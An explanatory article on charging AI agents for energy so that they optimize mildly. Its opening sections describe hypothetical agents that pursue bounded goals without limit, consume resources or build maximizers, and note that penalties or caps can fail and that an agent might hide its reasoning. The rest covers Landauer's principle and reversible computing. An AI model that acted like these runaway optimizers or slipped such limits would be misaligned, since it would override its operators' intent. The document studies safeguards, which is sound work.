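# Energy and thermodynamic cost as a measure of an agent's computation

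## Why charge an agent for the energy it uses to think

Every computer turns electrical energy into heat while it runs. Physicists who study the thermodynamics of computation ask how much of that energy a computation needs, and engineers ask how much a given machine uses. AI safety researchers are interested in energy use because a designer could charge an AI system for the energy it uses to think, which would give the system a reason to stop once it has done its task well enough.

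### A bounded goal does not bound effort

The worry behind charging an agent for energy arises even in small tasks. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online wiki on AI alignment, gives the example of an operator who asks a capable AI agent (a system that picks actions by how well they serve some objective) to paint one car pink. The objective scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing, and the goal seems to have a natural end.

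The agent can never be certain of success, because the paint might peel or the camera that checks the colour might be faulty. The agent therefore ranks plans by expected score, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink, and prefers a plan with a probability of 0.9999 to one with 0.999. A second coat of paint, a guard on the car, and a few thousand spare pink cars each raise that probability a little.

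Arbital gives a general condition for this kind of runaway. Suppose that for every prospect the agent could bring about, there is another that it ranks higher and that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) to achieve. An agent with such preferences would not stop until it had used up all the energy in the universe. This can happen even when the goal is not greedy, because although the score cannot exceed 1, a probability can keep getting closer to 1 without ever reaching it.

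*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) makes the same point with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. The broom earns no points per bucket, but even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it has a reason to add more water because the cauldron might have a leak.

The operator wanted mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for ever more extreme solutions. One obvious approach, called satisficing, is to let the agent carry out any plan that meets a threshold, such as a 95% chance of success. This permits mild behaviour but doesn't ensure it, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance also meets the threshold, and the agent has no reason to prefer the plan that takes less effort. Taylor and colleagues (2016) give the example of a clever system that has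 to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, and that strategy would be acceptable. According to Arbital, a satisficer may also build a maximizer and let it do the job.

### A price per joule, or a limit

Charging for energy would supply that reason. In its simplest form the agent maximizes

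U = u − λE

where u is the value of the task, E is the energy used in joules and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the price per joule. The term −λE is an energy penalty. It sits inside the agent's own objective and subtracts value for each joule used.

Suppose u is the probability that a car is pink and λ is one millionth per joule. Raising u from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009, which justifies using at most 900 joules. Raising it again to 0.99999 gains 0.00009, which justifies at most 90 more. Since u can't exceed 1, any plan that takes more than a million joules scores worse than doing nothing. λ therefore has to suit the task, because if painting a car takes two million joules, this agent's best plan is to leave the car alone.

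E could include the energy used by the computer that plans the job, the motors of the painting arm, the factory that made the paint, or all of these. The accounting boundary determines which energy flows and prepared resources count. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, would ideally penalize only deliberation, the computation an agent uses to find and compare possible actions before it acts. However, she expects that a real penalty would also apply to the computation needed to carry out the chosen action.

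An energy cap differs from a charge in that someone outside the agent limits its energy, regardless of the agent's objective. They could give it a battery of fixed size, for example, or cut the power after a million joules. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky describes the general idea behind limiting an AI's powers as "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure that the search returns the right answer.

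In theory, an energy penalty and an energy cap can lead to equally good plans. Suppose an agent that is penalized λ per joule chooses a plan that uses 1,000 joules. No plan that uses 1,000 joules or fewer can have a higher task value, because it would also have a higher U, and the agent would have chosen it instead. An agent with no penalty and a cap of 1,000 joules would therefore do exactly as well at the task. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) draws a similar link, for decision-makers in general, between maximizing utility under a limit on processing and trading utility off against processing.

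A cap on energy and a penalty for using it affect an agent differently when the task changes. An agent under a cap has no reason to save energy below the limit, so it may use its whole allowance to compute an easy answer to the twentieth decimal place. An agent under a penalty stops early on easy tasks. But if the task becomes a thousand times more valuable and the penalty per joule, λ, stays the same, the penalty becomes a thousand times smaller relative to the task's value. The agent may then use far more energy, whereas a cap would still hold it to the same limit.

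Both devices exist today in modest forms. Taylor and colleagues mention computer games, whose designers often limit how many moves ahead the machine may search so that people enjoy playing against it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) capped the reasoning of large language models at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens, the small pieces in which they produce text. It had to measure the energy separately, because a model can finish before it reaches its cap.

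Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, present both a budget and a penalty for energy use. They built a router, a small language model that assigns each question to one of nine other models. They wrote the goal as a budget, which is to maximize accuracy while keeping the average energy per question below B joules. This is looser than a hard cap because a single question may use more than B joules.

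For training, though, they used a penalty. The router earns 2 − λz when the chosen model answers correctly and −1 when it answers wrongly, however much energy the model used. Here z is the model's energy rank on that question, from 0 for the model that uses the least to 1 for the one that uses the most. If four models use 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 joules, their ranks are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so going from 85 to 95 joules lowers the reward for a correct answer as much as going from 280 to 3,800. This reward resembles U = u − λE, but its λ multiplies a rank instead of an amount of energy. Siddiqui and colleagues say that it does not guarantee any budget in joules.

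### Why energy, of all things

A designer could charge an agent for time or for the number of plans it considers instead of energy. Ideally, the designer would charge for optimization itself, but Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization". Energy is attractive because it seems to avoid this problem.

One reason is that thinking is physical. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) point out that any real decision-maker is a physical system, so processing information always involves a physical process. They illustrate this with a gas particle in a box. To go from "the particle is somewhere in the box" to "the particle is in this part of the box", something has to push in a wall, which takes work. On this view, an agent might hide its reasoning from someone reading its output, but it can't reason without a physical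 process taking place.

Engineers can also measure the energy a program uses without understanding the program or deciding which parts of its computation count as thought. Siddiqui and colleagues read the power sensor on a graphics processor every fifth of a second, subtracted the power the processor draws when idle, and added up the rest over the time it took to produce the answer.

Another, more limited reason to charge for energy is that its unit, the joule, does not depend on the programming language or the chip. A count of steps depends on what the language treats as one step, and a count of seconds depends on how fast the chip is. The number of joules that a given search takes still depends on the machine. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) accordingly treats energy as something to study together with time and memory, the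 resources that computer scientists usually measure, and with the physical constraints on the device.

### Energy, entropy and two kinds of reversibility

The joule is the unit of energy. Lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. The watt is the unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and equals one joule per second. A chip that draws 300 watts for ten seconds therefore uses 3,000 joules.

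Energy can enter or leave a system as work or as heat. Work is an orderly transfer, as when a hand pushes a piston or a power supply drives a current through a circuit. Heat is a disorderly transfer caused by a difference in temperature, as when a hot cup of coffee warms the table. By the first law of thermodynamics, the change in a system's energy equals the work done on it plus the heat it absorbs. So a processor that ends a task with the same stored energy it started with must have given off, as heat, all the work the power supply did on it.

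Heat flows from higher temperature to lower. Physicists measure temperature in kelvin, and a warm room is at about 300 kelvin. The Boltzmann constant, k, converts temperature into energy. BIPM's *SI unit*, the official definition of the kelvin, fixes k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, kT (k times the temperature) is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is roughly the energy of a single molecule's random thermal motion, and it sets the energy scale for the physics of single bits.

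Entropy is a measure of how many states a system might be in. For information the usual unit is the bit, and the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each state and Σ means adding up over all of them. A fair coin that has landed under a cup has an entropy of one bit, and a coin in plain view has none. Physicists use the same sum with a different constant, S = −k Σ p ln p, which comes out in joules per kelvin. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. A gas molecule that could be in either half of a box has that much more entropy than a molecule known to be in the left half.

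By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, on average. Suppose coffee at 350 kelvin passes one joule of heat to a room at 300 kelvin. The coffee loses 1/350 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains 1/300, so the total rises by about 0.0005 joules per kelvin. This rise is called the entropy production. A process that produces no entropy is thermodynamically reversible, meaning it could run backwards with no lasting change to the rest of the world. Squeezing a gas extremely slowly, with surroundings that stay at one temperature, is nearly reversible. Sagawa (2017) points out in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* that letting a gas rush into the empty half of a box is irreversible no matter how slowly someone removes the dividing wall.

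An operation on information is logically reversible if its input can always be recovered from its output. Sagawa compares three simple operations, and the table gives their entropies in bits when all inputs are equally likely.

| Operation | What it does | Entropy before | Entropy after | Logically reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | Turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| ERASE | Turns either value into 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
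| AND | Gives 1 if both input bits are 1, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.81 | No |

Logical reversibility concerns only the 0s and 1s, while thermodynamic reversibility concerns the whole physical process, including heat in the surroundings. An ordinary chip that performs NOT preserves the information but still releases heat, so its operation is logically but not thermodynamically reversible. Maroney argues in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* that neither property implies the other. They are still linked through Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the average heat released by erasing a random bit.

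### Three quantities to keep apart

"The energy cost of thinking" can mean different things. One is the minimum energy that the laws of physics would let any device use to get from the given inputs to the required outputs. Another is the energy that a particular machine actually uses, including what goes on moving data and on current that leaks through the circuits. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* notes that for today's computers this is orders of magnitude above the minimum given by Landauer's principle. The amount of deliberation is a separate quantity, naturally measured in units such as plans compared or positions searched rather than in joules.

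Suppose a chess program examines a million positions before it moves. It deliberates equally on an old laptop and a new one, and the minimum energy for the computation is the same at the same temperature, but the measured energy use will probably differ. If the program then examines ten million positions on a chip that uses a twentieth of the energy per position, it deliberates ten times as much but uses half the energy. The penalty in U = u − λE applies to the measured energy, whereas the worry about the pink car concerned how hard the agent searches and how far it goes in acting on what it finds.

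## Why erasing information costs energy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to release heat when it discards information, however well it is built. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one random bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average.

### One particle in a box

Suppose a box has a thin partition across the middle and holds a single gas particle, which is equally likely to be in either half. The box stores a 0 if the particle is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. The room around the box has temperature T, and the particle exchanges energy with the room each time it hits a wall. Erasing the bit means carrying out a procedure that leaves the particle on the left, wherever it started.

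In one such procedure, someone first pulls out the partition, which takes no work. The particle can now move through the whole box. They then push a piston in very slowly from the right-hand end to the middle, which takes work because the particle keeps hitting the piston. Finally, they put the partition back in the middle and withdraw the piston, so the box now stores a 0.

A gas of one particle in a volume v has an average pressure of kT/v. The work needed to squeeze it from the full volume V into half of it is therefore

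W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the start. By the first law, all the work done by the piston has gone into the room as heat.

The second law rules out a cheaper procedure. At the start the particle could be in either half, and at the end it can only be in the left half, so the entropy of the memory has fallen by k ln 2. The total entropy can't fall on average, which means that the entropy of the room must have risen by at least k ln 2. Heat Q raises the room's entropy by Q/T. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and

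Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the Landauer bound.

Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, also gave an argument from mechanics. He considered a particle that can rest in either of two wells separated by a hill, and asked whether a single time-varying force could bring it to rest in the right-hand well from either starting point. Without friction, no such force exists. If it did, running the motion backwards would let a particle starting at rest in the right-hand well end up in two different places under the same force, but the laws of motion allow only one outcome. With friction the task is easy, because the surroundings can end up in a different state for each starting well.

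At 300 kelvin the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so erasing a gigabyte of random data releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. That much energy would lift an apple by less than the width of an atom.

### A bit whose value is known

The bound applies to random bits. Suppose an operator knows that the particle is in the right half of the box. She can move the partition and the right-hand wall to the left together, keeping the distance between them fixed. The particle pushes equally hard on both, so she recovers from the partition the work she does on the wall, and the particle ends up on the left with no net work. If she knows that the particle is already on the left, she does nothing.

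Landauer describes the same method for the particle in two wells, pushing it over the hill and then recovering the energy as it rolls down the other side. He points out that this takes a different routine for each value of the bit. Computers, however, normally run the same operation whatever the data.

If the operator uses the all-purpose procedure on a bit she already knows, it still releases kT ln 2 of heat into the room. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2003) compares this to letting a gas leak into an empty chamber and then compressing it back. The gas could have pushed a piston as it expanded but didn't, and compressing it takes work.

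For a random bit, the same procedure produces no entropy overall, because the memory loses k ln 2 and the room gains k ln 2. To reverse the process, someone could let the particle push the piston out slowly, recovering kT ln 2 of work, and then put the partition back in the middle. The particle would then be equally likely to be in either half, as it was before the erasure. Erasing a random bit can therefore be thermodynamically reversible even though it is logically irreversible, which is half of Maroney's point that neither kind of reversibility implies the other.

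The operator's knowledge must be stored somewhere, perhaps in another part of the same computer. In Bennett's example, two registers, x and y, hold the same data. The instruction y := y − x sets y to zero, and y := y + x restores it, so clearing the spare copy is logically reversible and has no minimum energy requirement. Clearing x afterwards does require a minimum amount of energy if its contents are random, because no copy remains. So the minimum energy for clearing a gigabyte could be 23 trillionths of a joule or zero, depending on what the rest of the machine holds. A calculation's intermediate results also follow from its input, which lets a reversible computer clear them without losing information.

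### Szilard's engine and Maxwell's demon

The link between information and heat is older than computers. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that operates a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools down, although nobody has done any work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, which would break the second law of thermodynamics.

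Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in 1929. His engine uses the same box as above, and goes through a cycle:

1. The demon puts a partition in the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which side the molecule is on.
3. It connects the partition to a weight in such a way that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty side.
4. When the molecule has the whole box to itself again, the demon removes the partition and starts over.

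Each cycle draws kT ln 2 of heat from the room and turns all of it into work. If nothing else changed, the engine could run forever on heat from its surroundings.

According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025), Szilard accepted that entropy must rise somewhere in the cycle but did not say where. Bennett finds Szilard's paper ambiguous because most of the text seems to attribute the increase to measurement, but in the detailed mathematics at the end it occurs in the resetting step. Léon Brillouin argued in 1951 that measurement caused the increase. His demon needs light to see the molecule, and the light must stand out against the glow of the warm walls. Producing such light takes more energy than the demon gains.

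By the 1950s people had extended this idea to computing. Landauer (1994) recalls in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* that it seemed natural to assume every elementary step of logic required a minimum energy of about kT. His 1961 paper tied this minimum to discarding information instead.

Bennett applied this to the demon. He argued that measurement in principle requires no minimum release of heat, because it amounts to copying. The demon's memory starts in a standard blank state and changes to L or R to match the molecule's position. This step is logically reversible, and Bennett described mechanisms that could perform it with no minimum release of heat. But after the weight has risen, the memory still holds L or R at random. The demon has to clear it before the next cycle, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, all that the cycle produced. Oliver Penrose independently reached a similar conclusion.

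The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton thought they had found a way around this. They gave the demon a program with two branches. If the molecule is on the right, the demon runs a branch that ends by changing its memory from R to L. The memory's value is known within that branch, so changing it takes no energy. If the molecule is on the left, the memory already reads L. Either way, the demon is ready for another cycle and seems to have used no energy to reset its memory.

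Bennett replies that the demon must still dissipate energy, but now because of the program's flow of control. Both branches lead back to the same first instruction, and once the demon reaches it, nothing in the demon records which branch it took. Two possible states have become one, just as in erasing a bit. Counting only explicit "delete" instructions would therefore underestimate the minimum energy a program must dissipate.

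### Uneven odds and uneven memories

Landauer's kT ln 2 is a special case. Let ΔS be the change in the memory's entropy, which is negative when the entropy falls. The same argument from the second law then gives

heat ≥ −TΔS

Suppose a bit is 0 with 90% probability. Its entropy is about 0.47 bits, so erasing it releases at least 0.47 kT ln 2 of heat on average, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

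To reach that minimum in the box, the operator first slides the partition slowly to the right until 90% of the box lies to its left, matching the 90% probability that the particle is there. The particle therefore usually pushes the partition to the right, and on average the operator gains 0.37 kT of work. She then takes out the partition and squeezes the particle into the left half as before, which takes 0.69 kT (kT ln 2) of work. The net work she supplies is 0.32 kT, which is the minimum. If she skips the first step, she has to supply the full kT ln 2.

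A memory can also be built unevenly. Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Minimal Energy Cost for Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that such a memory can break the usual form of Landauer's principle. In their example, 0 and 1 are equally likely, but the partition leaves four fifths of the box's volume for a particle storing a 0 and one fifth for a particle storing a 1.

To erase this memory, the operator first moves the partition to the middle, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. She then removes it and squeezes the particle into the left-hand four fifths, which takes 0.22 kT of work, so the average net work is zero. The memory has lost one bit of information, but the particle has more room on average than before. The entropy of its position within its compartment has risen by k ln 2, which exactly offsets the lost bit. The general bound still holds, because ΔS is zero when it includes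 both kinds of entropy.

The work saved is instead needed to store the next measurement. Recording a 0 takes no work, but recording a 1 takes 2 kT ln 2, because the particle must be squeezed into the small compartment. Half of the results are 1s, so the average is kT ln 2. Sagawa and Ueda give formulas for any position of the partition, and the table applies them to three cases.

| Share of the box for a 0 | Average work to record a result | Average work to erase it | Total |
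|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | kT ln 2 | kT ln 2 |
| 4/5 | kT ln 2 | 0 | kT ln 2 |
| 1/5 | −kT ln 2 | 2 kT ln 2 | kT ln 2 |

In the last case, recording a result yields work and erasing it costs twice the usual amount. Sagawa and Ueda proved a bound on the total:

W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT × I

Here I is the information that the memory gains about the measured system, measured in units where one bit equals ln 2. If the memory records a random bit correctly only 90% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits, and the minimum total energy falls to 0.53 kT ln 2. The most energy a demon can extract using such a measurement falls by the same proportion, so the demon still can't make a net gain.

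If the accounting boundary includes only the erasure of a computation's memory, the minimum energy for the same bit could be zero, kT ln 2, or more than that, depending on how the memory was built. If it includes the whole cycle of recording and erasing, the minimum doesn't depend on the memory's design.

### Erasure in the laboratory

Nobody tested the principle directly for fifty years, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure with a thermometer. Physicists solved this problem by calculating the energy from the motion of a single particle. If they know the shape of the wells that hold the particle and track its position, they can calculate how much work the changing wells do on it.

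Bérut and colleagues used this method in 2012. They trapped a microscopic bead in liquid with laser light that formed two wells, and the well containing the bead represented the bit's value. They started the bead in each well half of the time so that the bit was random, according to *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle*, an online explanation of the experiment. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the energy landscape towards one well, and then restored the original landscape. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2.

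However, Bérut and colleagues' bead did not always end up in the intended well. Their laser method gave them limited control over the shape of the wells, so they had to correct their results for incomplete erasure (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014, *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*).

Jun and colleagues built a trap with two wells defined by a computer program. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, as it drifted in water. Every 10 milliseconds the computer found the particle, calculated the force that the wells would exert at that point, and applied it with electrodes. This let them make the barrier between the wells as high as 13 kT, so that the particle would cross by chance only about once in a hundred of their longest erasure cycles.

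The experimenters ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells, raised the barrier and removed the tilt, so that the particle always finished on the right. In the other, they left out only the tilt, so the particle finished on either side at random and nothing was erased. They collected an hour of data for each cycle length. Because fast erasure takes extra work, they then estimated the work that infinitely slow cycles would need.

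| Procedure | Measured work | Predicted minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Full erasure | 0.71 ± 0.03 kT | 0.69 kT |
| No erasure | 0.05 ± 0.03 kT | 0 |

The control is the most informative part of the test because it shows that slowly raising and lowering the barrier takes almost no work, and that the work comes from reducing two possible states to one.

In some individual cycles, the work was less than kT ln 2, and it could even be negative, when collisions happened to push the particle the right way. Landauer's principle allows this because it limits only the average work over many erasures.

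The figure of 0.71 kT covers only the work done on the particle, not the energy used by the camera, the computer or the light. The particle was lit by a 5-milliwatt laser. At that power, a laser emits 0.075 joules in one 15-second cycle, about 26 billion billion times as much energy as the erasure needed. Counting only the work on the particle is a good way to test a law of physics, but a meter measuring the laboratory's total power use could not have detected the erasure.

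Other groups have moved from beads to hardware closer to that of computers. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) cites a test by Hong and colleagues on single nanometre-sized magnetic memory bits. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) also reviews work with trapped ions, nuclear magnetic resonance and superconducting devices.

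No such experiment can prove that a lower bound holds for every system. The online note *Landauer's Principle* (2016), whose writer says he is undecided about the principle, makes this complaint about Bérut and colleagues. He rightly points out that failing to do better with one system is far from showing that nobody could do better with any system. The general claim has to come from theory, and the critics dispute that theory.

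### Proof or restatement?

The derivation from the box assumed the second law. In 1998 Earman and Norton turned this into a dilemma, which Norton restates in *Too Good to Be True* (2026). If the demon is an ordinary physical system to which the second law applies, it must fail for that reason alone, and the discussion of memory and erasure merely illustrates how. If the second law may not apply to the demon, defenders of the principle need an independent reason to believe that information and heat are linked, and Earman and Norton argue that nobody has given one.

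Bennett considers this the best of the objections and concedes much of it, agreeing that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He still thinks the principle is useful because it corrects the mistaken belief of von Neumann, Brillouin and others that every act of handling information requires at least about kT of energy. Bub makes similar arguments in *Maxwell's demon and the thermodynamics of computation*.

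Others have looked for a stricter proof of Landauer's principle. Norton (2005) complained that the principle was vaguely formulated and its justifications rudimentary. *Going Round in Circles* (2014) recounts how Ladyman and colleagues then offered a new proof, Norton argued it was unsound, and Ladyman and Robertson defended it.

Sagawa and Ueda instead prove the bound without explicitly assuming the second law. They assume that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and that everything then evolves according to the basic laws of motion, which preserve the entropy of the whole. Norton replies that proofs of this kind start from standard results of thermal physics, which amount to the second law under another name. This seems right, but it does little to weaken the bound. Engineers rely on the maximum efficiency of steam engines, which also follows from the second law. If this were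 the only objection, the minimum energy of a computation would be exactly what Landauer said.

Norton's next objection could change the figure for how much energy erasure requires. The formula for entropy uses probabilities, which in the physics of heat describe something that moves. A gas particle with a 50% chance of being on the left spends half its time there. A stored bit stays where it is, so the 50% describes only somebody's uncertainty about it. Norton argues that this second kind of probability doesn't belong in the entropy formula. He finds that the formula gives the right energy for erasure only when the odds of the stored values match the odds that the particle would settle into once the barrier was gone.

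For a random bit in an even box, the two sets of odds match, and both sides arrive at k ln 2. The disagreement matters for a bit with odds of 90 to 10. Defenders can point to the operator who slides the partition first, which makes the odds match and lowers the average heat, but she needs to know the odds to do this. If Norton is right, calculating the minimum heat requires knowing how the memory works and what procedure clears it, as well as the statistics of the data.

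### If measurement or every step has a cost

Some critics agree that information processing must produce a minimum amount of entropy, but attribute it to a step other than erasure. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, attributes it to measurement, much as Brillouin did. A real gas molecule is a quantum object, and before the partition goes in, it has no definite position on the left or the right. Inserting the partition confines it to one half. By the uncertainty principle, a narrower range of positions means a wider range of momenta, and Kastner calculates that this raises the entropy by k ln 2 before anyone looks in the box.

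This is a minority view, and it depends on counting only the spread in momentum, not in position, as thermodynamic entropy. The control experiment by Jun and colleagues also fits poorly with it, because raising a barrier confined a particle to one side using close to zero energy, although a bead in water is very different from a lone gas molecule. If Kastner is right, a minimum-energy account of a computer would count the same amount, k ln 2, for acquiring information rather than for discarding it.

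Norton's objection about thermal fluctuations would make a larger difference. At the scale of molecules everything jiggles, so a step that has just gone forward can easily go back. To make a step likely to stay completed, Norton argues, the device has to create entropy:

ΔS = k ln(W₂/W₁)

W₂ is the probability that the step is completed, and W₁ is the probability that it returns to the start. If a designer wants odds of 20 to 1 in favor of completion, each step has to create about 3k of entropy. At 300 kelvin, this corresponds to 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about four times the Landauer bound. A computation of a million such steps would then need at least 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, even if it erased nothing.

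This contradicts what Landauer and Bennett believed. *Information Is Physical* (Landauer, 1991) states that a computer has no unavoidable energy use per step, and Bennett holds that the energy dissipated by a logically reversible step can approach zero as the machine runs more slowly. *Landauer's Principle*, which takes no final position, doubts part of Norton's argument. It accepts his calculation that every stage of a reversible computation must be equally probable, but not that the stages must therefore come in random order. Its example is a clock hand, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial but still passes the hours in order.

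If Norton were right, energy would in one respect measure thinking better than it does under Landauer's principle, because the minimum energy for a computation would grow with the number of steps. A program that took ten times as many steps to choose its next move would need at least ten times the energy. Under Landauer's principle, the minimum depends on how much information the computer erases, so a long search that erases nothing has no minimum. Energy would still track deliberation only loosely under Norton's view, because his steps are physical ones, and he notes that some designs reduce the energy they need by merging a whole computation into one long, slow step.

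The difference would be negligible on present hardware. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that modern computers use about a billion times as much energy as the Landauer bound, so a minimum four times as high would still be only a few billionths of what they use.

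## How a computer can avoid erasing information

The Landauer bound applies only to information that a computer discards, so it would not apply to a computer that discarded nothing. Landauer considered such a machine, but it would have to record every step it took, and the record would eventually fill its memory. The computer would then have to erase the record, which would release the heat it had avoided. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer came to believe the idea was a dead end. His colleague Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that a computer can clear its record without erasing it.

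### Gates that lose nothing

Engineers build computer chips from gates, small circuits that each turn a few input bits into an output. The table gives the output of an AND gate for every possible input.

| a | b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who sees an AND gate output a 1 can work out the inputs, but a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. In *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, Wolpert (2019) calls a set of inputs that share an output an island, so AND has one island of three input pairs and another of one. If all four pairs are equally likely, a gate that keeps only its output loses 1.19 bits and has to release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat on average at 300 kelvin.

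A reversible version of AND needs a third bit. Keeping one of the inputs is not enough, because if the gate outputs a and a AND b, the input pairs 00 and 01 both give 00. The Toffoli gate leaves a and b unchanged and flips the third bit, c, if a and b are both 1.

| a, b, c before | a, b, c after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
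| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The eight possible inputs all give different results, so the input can always be recovered. If c starts at 0, it ends up holding a AND b. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. The same gate can also perform NOT, because it flips c when a and b are both 1, and it can copy a bit, because c becomes a copy of a when b is 1 and c starts at 0.

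In *Conservative Logic* (1982), Fredkin and Toffoli wanted a model of computing that reflected two features of physics: its laws are reversible, and quantities such as energy stay constant. The Fredkin gate has both features. It swaps two bits if a third, the control bit, is 1. To compute a AND b, a designer uses a as the control bit and sets the other two to b and 0. The bit that started as 0 then becomes b if a is 1 and stays 0 otherwise.

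The gate only moves bits around, so the number of 1s never changes. A billiard ball could therefore represent a 1, and the absence of a ball a 0. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) cites a billiard-ball computer as a thought experiment in which computing dissipates no energy.

A Toffoli gate uses one blank bit of memory for every AND it performs, and the inputs stay in memory too. A calculation with a million ANDs would fill a million blank bits with unneeded intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided.

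### Compute, copy, uncompute

Bennett's solution relies on the fact that the program and the input together determine every entry in the record, so the machine can remove the entries one by one by running the computation backwards. Robert Keyes had remarked in 1970 that a saved record might allow this, but thought it impractical for a general-purpose computer. An obvious drawback is that running backwards also turns the answer back into the input. Bennett's machine therefore copies the answer first:

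1. It computes the answer, and records whatever it would otherwise have thrown away.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the computation backwards, which clears the record and restores the input.

The backward run is what computer scientists call uncomputing.

Suppose an agent has scored three plans 4, 7 and 5, and needs to find the highest score. An ordinary program goes through the list and keeps the highest score so far in one memory cell. When it reaches the 7, it overwrites the 4. A reversible program saves the old value in the record before it writes the new one. The table shows its memory after each step, apart from the list of scores, which stays in memory throughout.

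| Step | Best so far | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | blank | blank |
| Compare with 4 | 4 | 0 | blank |
| Compare with 7 | 7 | 0, 4 | blank |
| Compare with 5 | 7 | 0, 4, 7 | blank |
| Copy the answer | 7 | 0, 4, 7 | 7 |
| Undo the comparison with 5 | 7 | 0, 4 | 7 |
| Undo the comparison with 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Undo the comparison with 4 | 0 | blank | 7 |

Undoing a comparison doesn't erase anything either. The "best so far" cell always holds the larger of the latest entry in the record and the score from the list, and both numbers are still in memory. The program can compute the larger one again and subtract it from the cell, leaving zero. It then moves the latest entry in the record back into the cell.

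At the end, the memory holds the three scores and the answer, 7. The cells used for the record are blank again, so the next computation can use them. The computation has used up only the blank memory that now holds the answer, which is three bits if scores run from 0 to 7. As long as the agent still has the list of scores, it can make these three bits blank again without erasing them, by repeating the computation and subtracting the result from the answer cell.

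The machine usually has to keep its input as well as its answer. Many sets of scores have a maximum of 7, including 1, 7 and 2, so a machine left with only the answer would have lost information. Bennett showed that a machine can end up with only the answer if the answer determines the input, as when converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the machine also has a program for the reverse calculation. It uses this second program to work out the input from the answer, which gives it two copies of the input. It then uses one copy to cancel the other, and runs the second program backwards to remove the remaining copy.

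Bennett also found the difference between uncomputing and erasing in living cells. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a gene from DNA into RNA, one chemical letter at a time. With the right concentrations of chemicals, the enzyme would run backwards and compare each letter of RNA with the DNA before removing it. Cells normally break down old RNA with other enzymes, which do not check it against the DNA. There are four possible letters, so each carries up to two bits, and breaking down RNA without this check takes an extra kT ln 4 of energy per letter. Bennett suggests that for cells the speed and flexibility of erasing outweigh this extra energy.

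The construction works for any program. Bennett proved this for Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. His reversible version has one tape for the work, one for the record and one for the answer. Whenever it applies a rule, it writes the rule's number on the record tape. Vitányi points out that Lecerf had published a reversible simulation of Turing machines ten years earlier, but few people noticed it.

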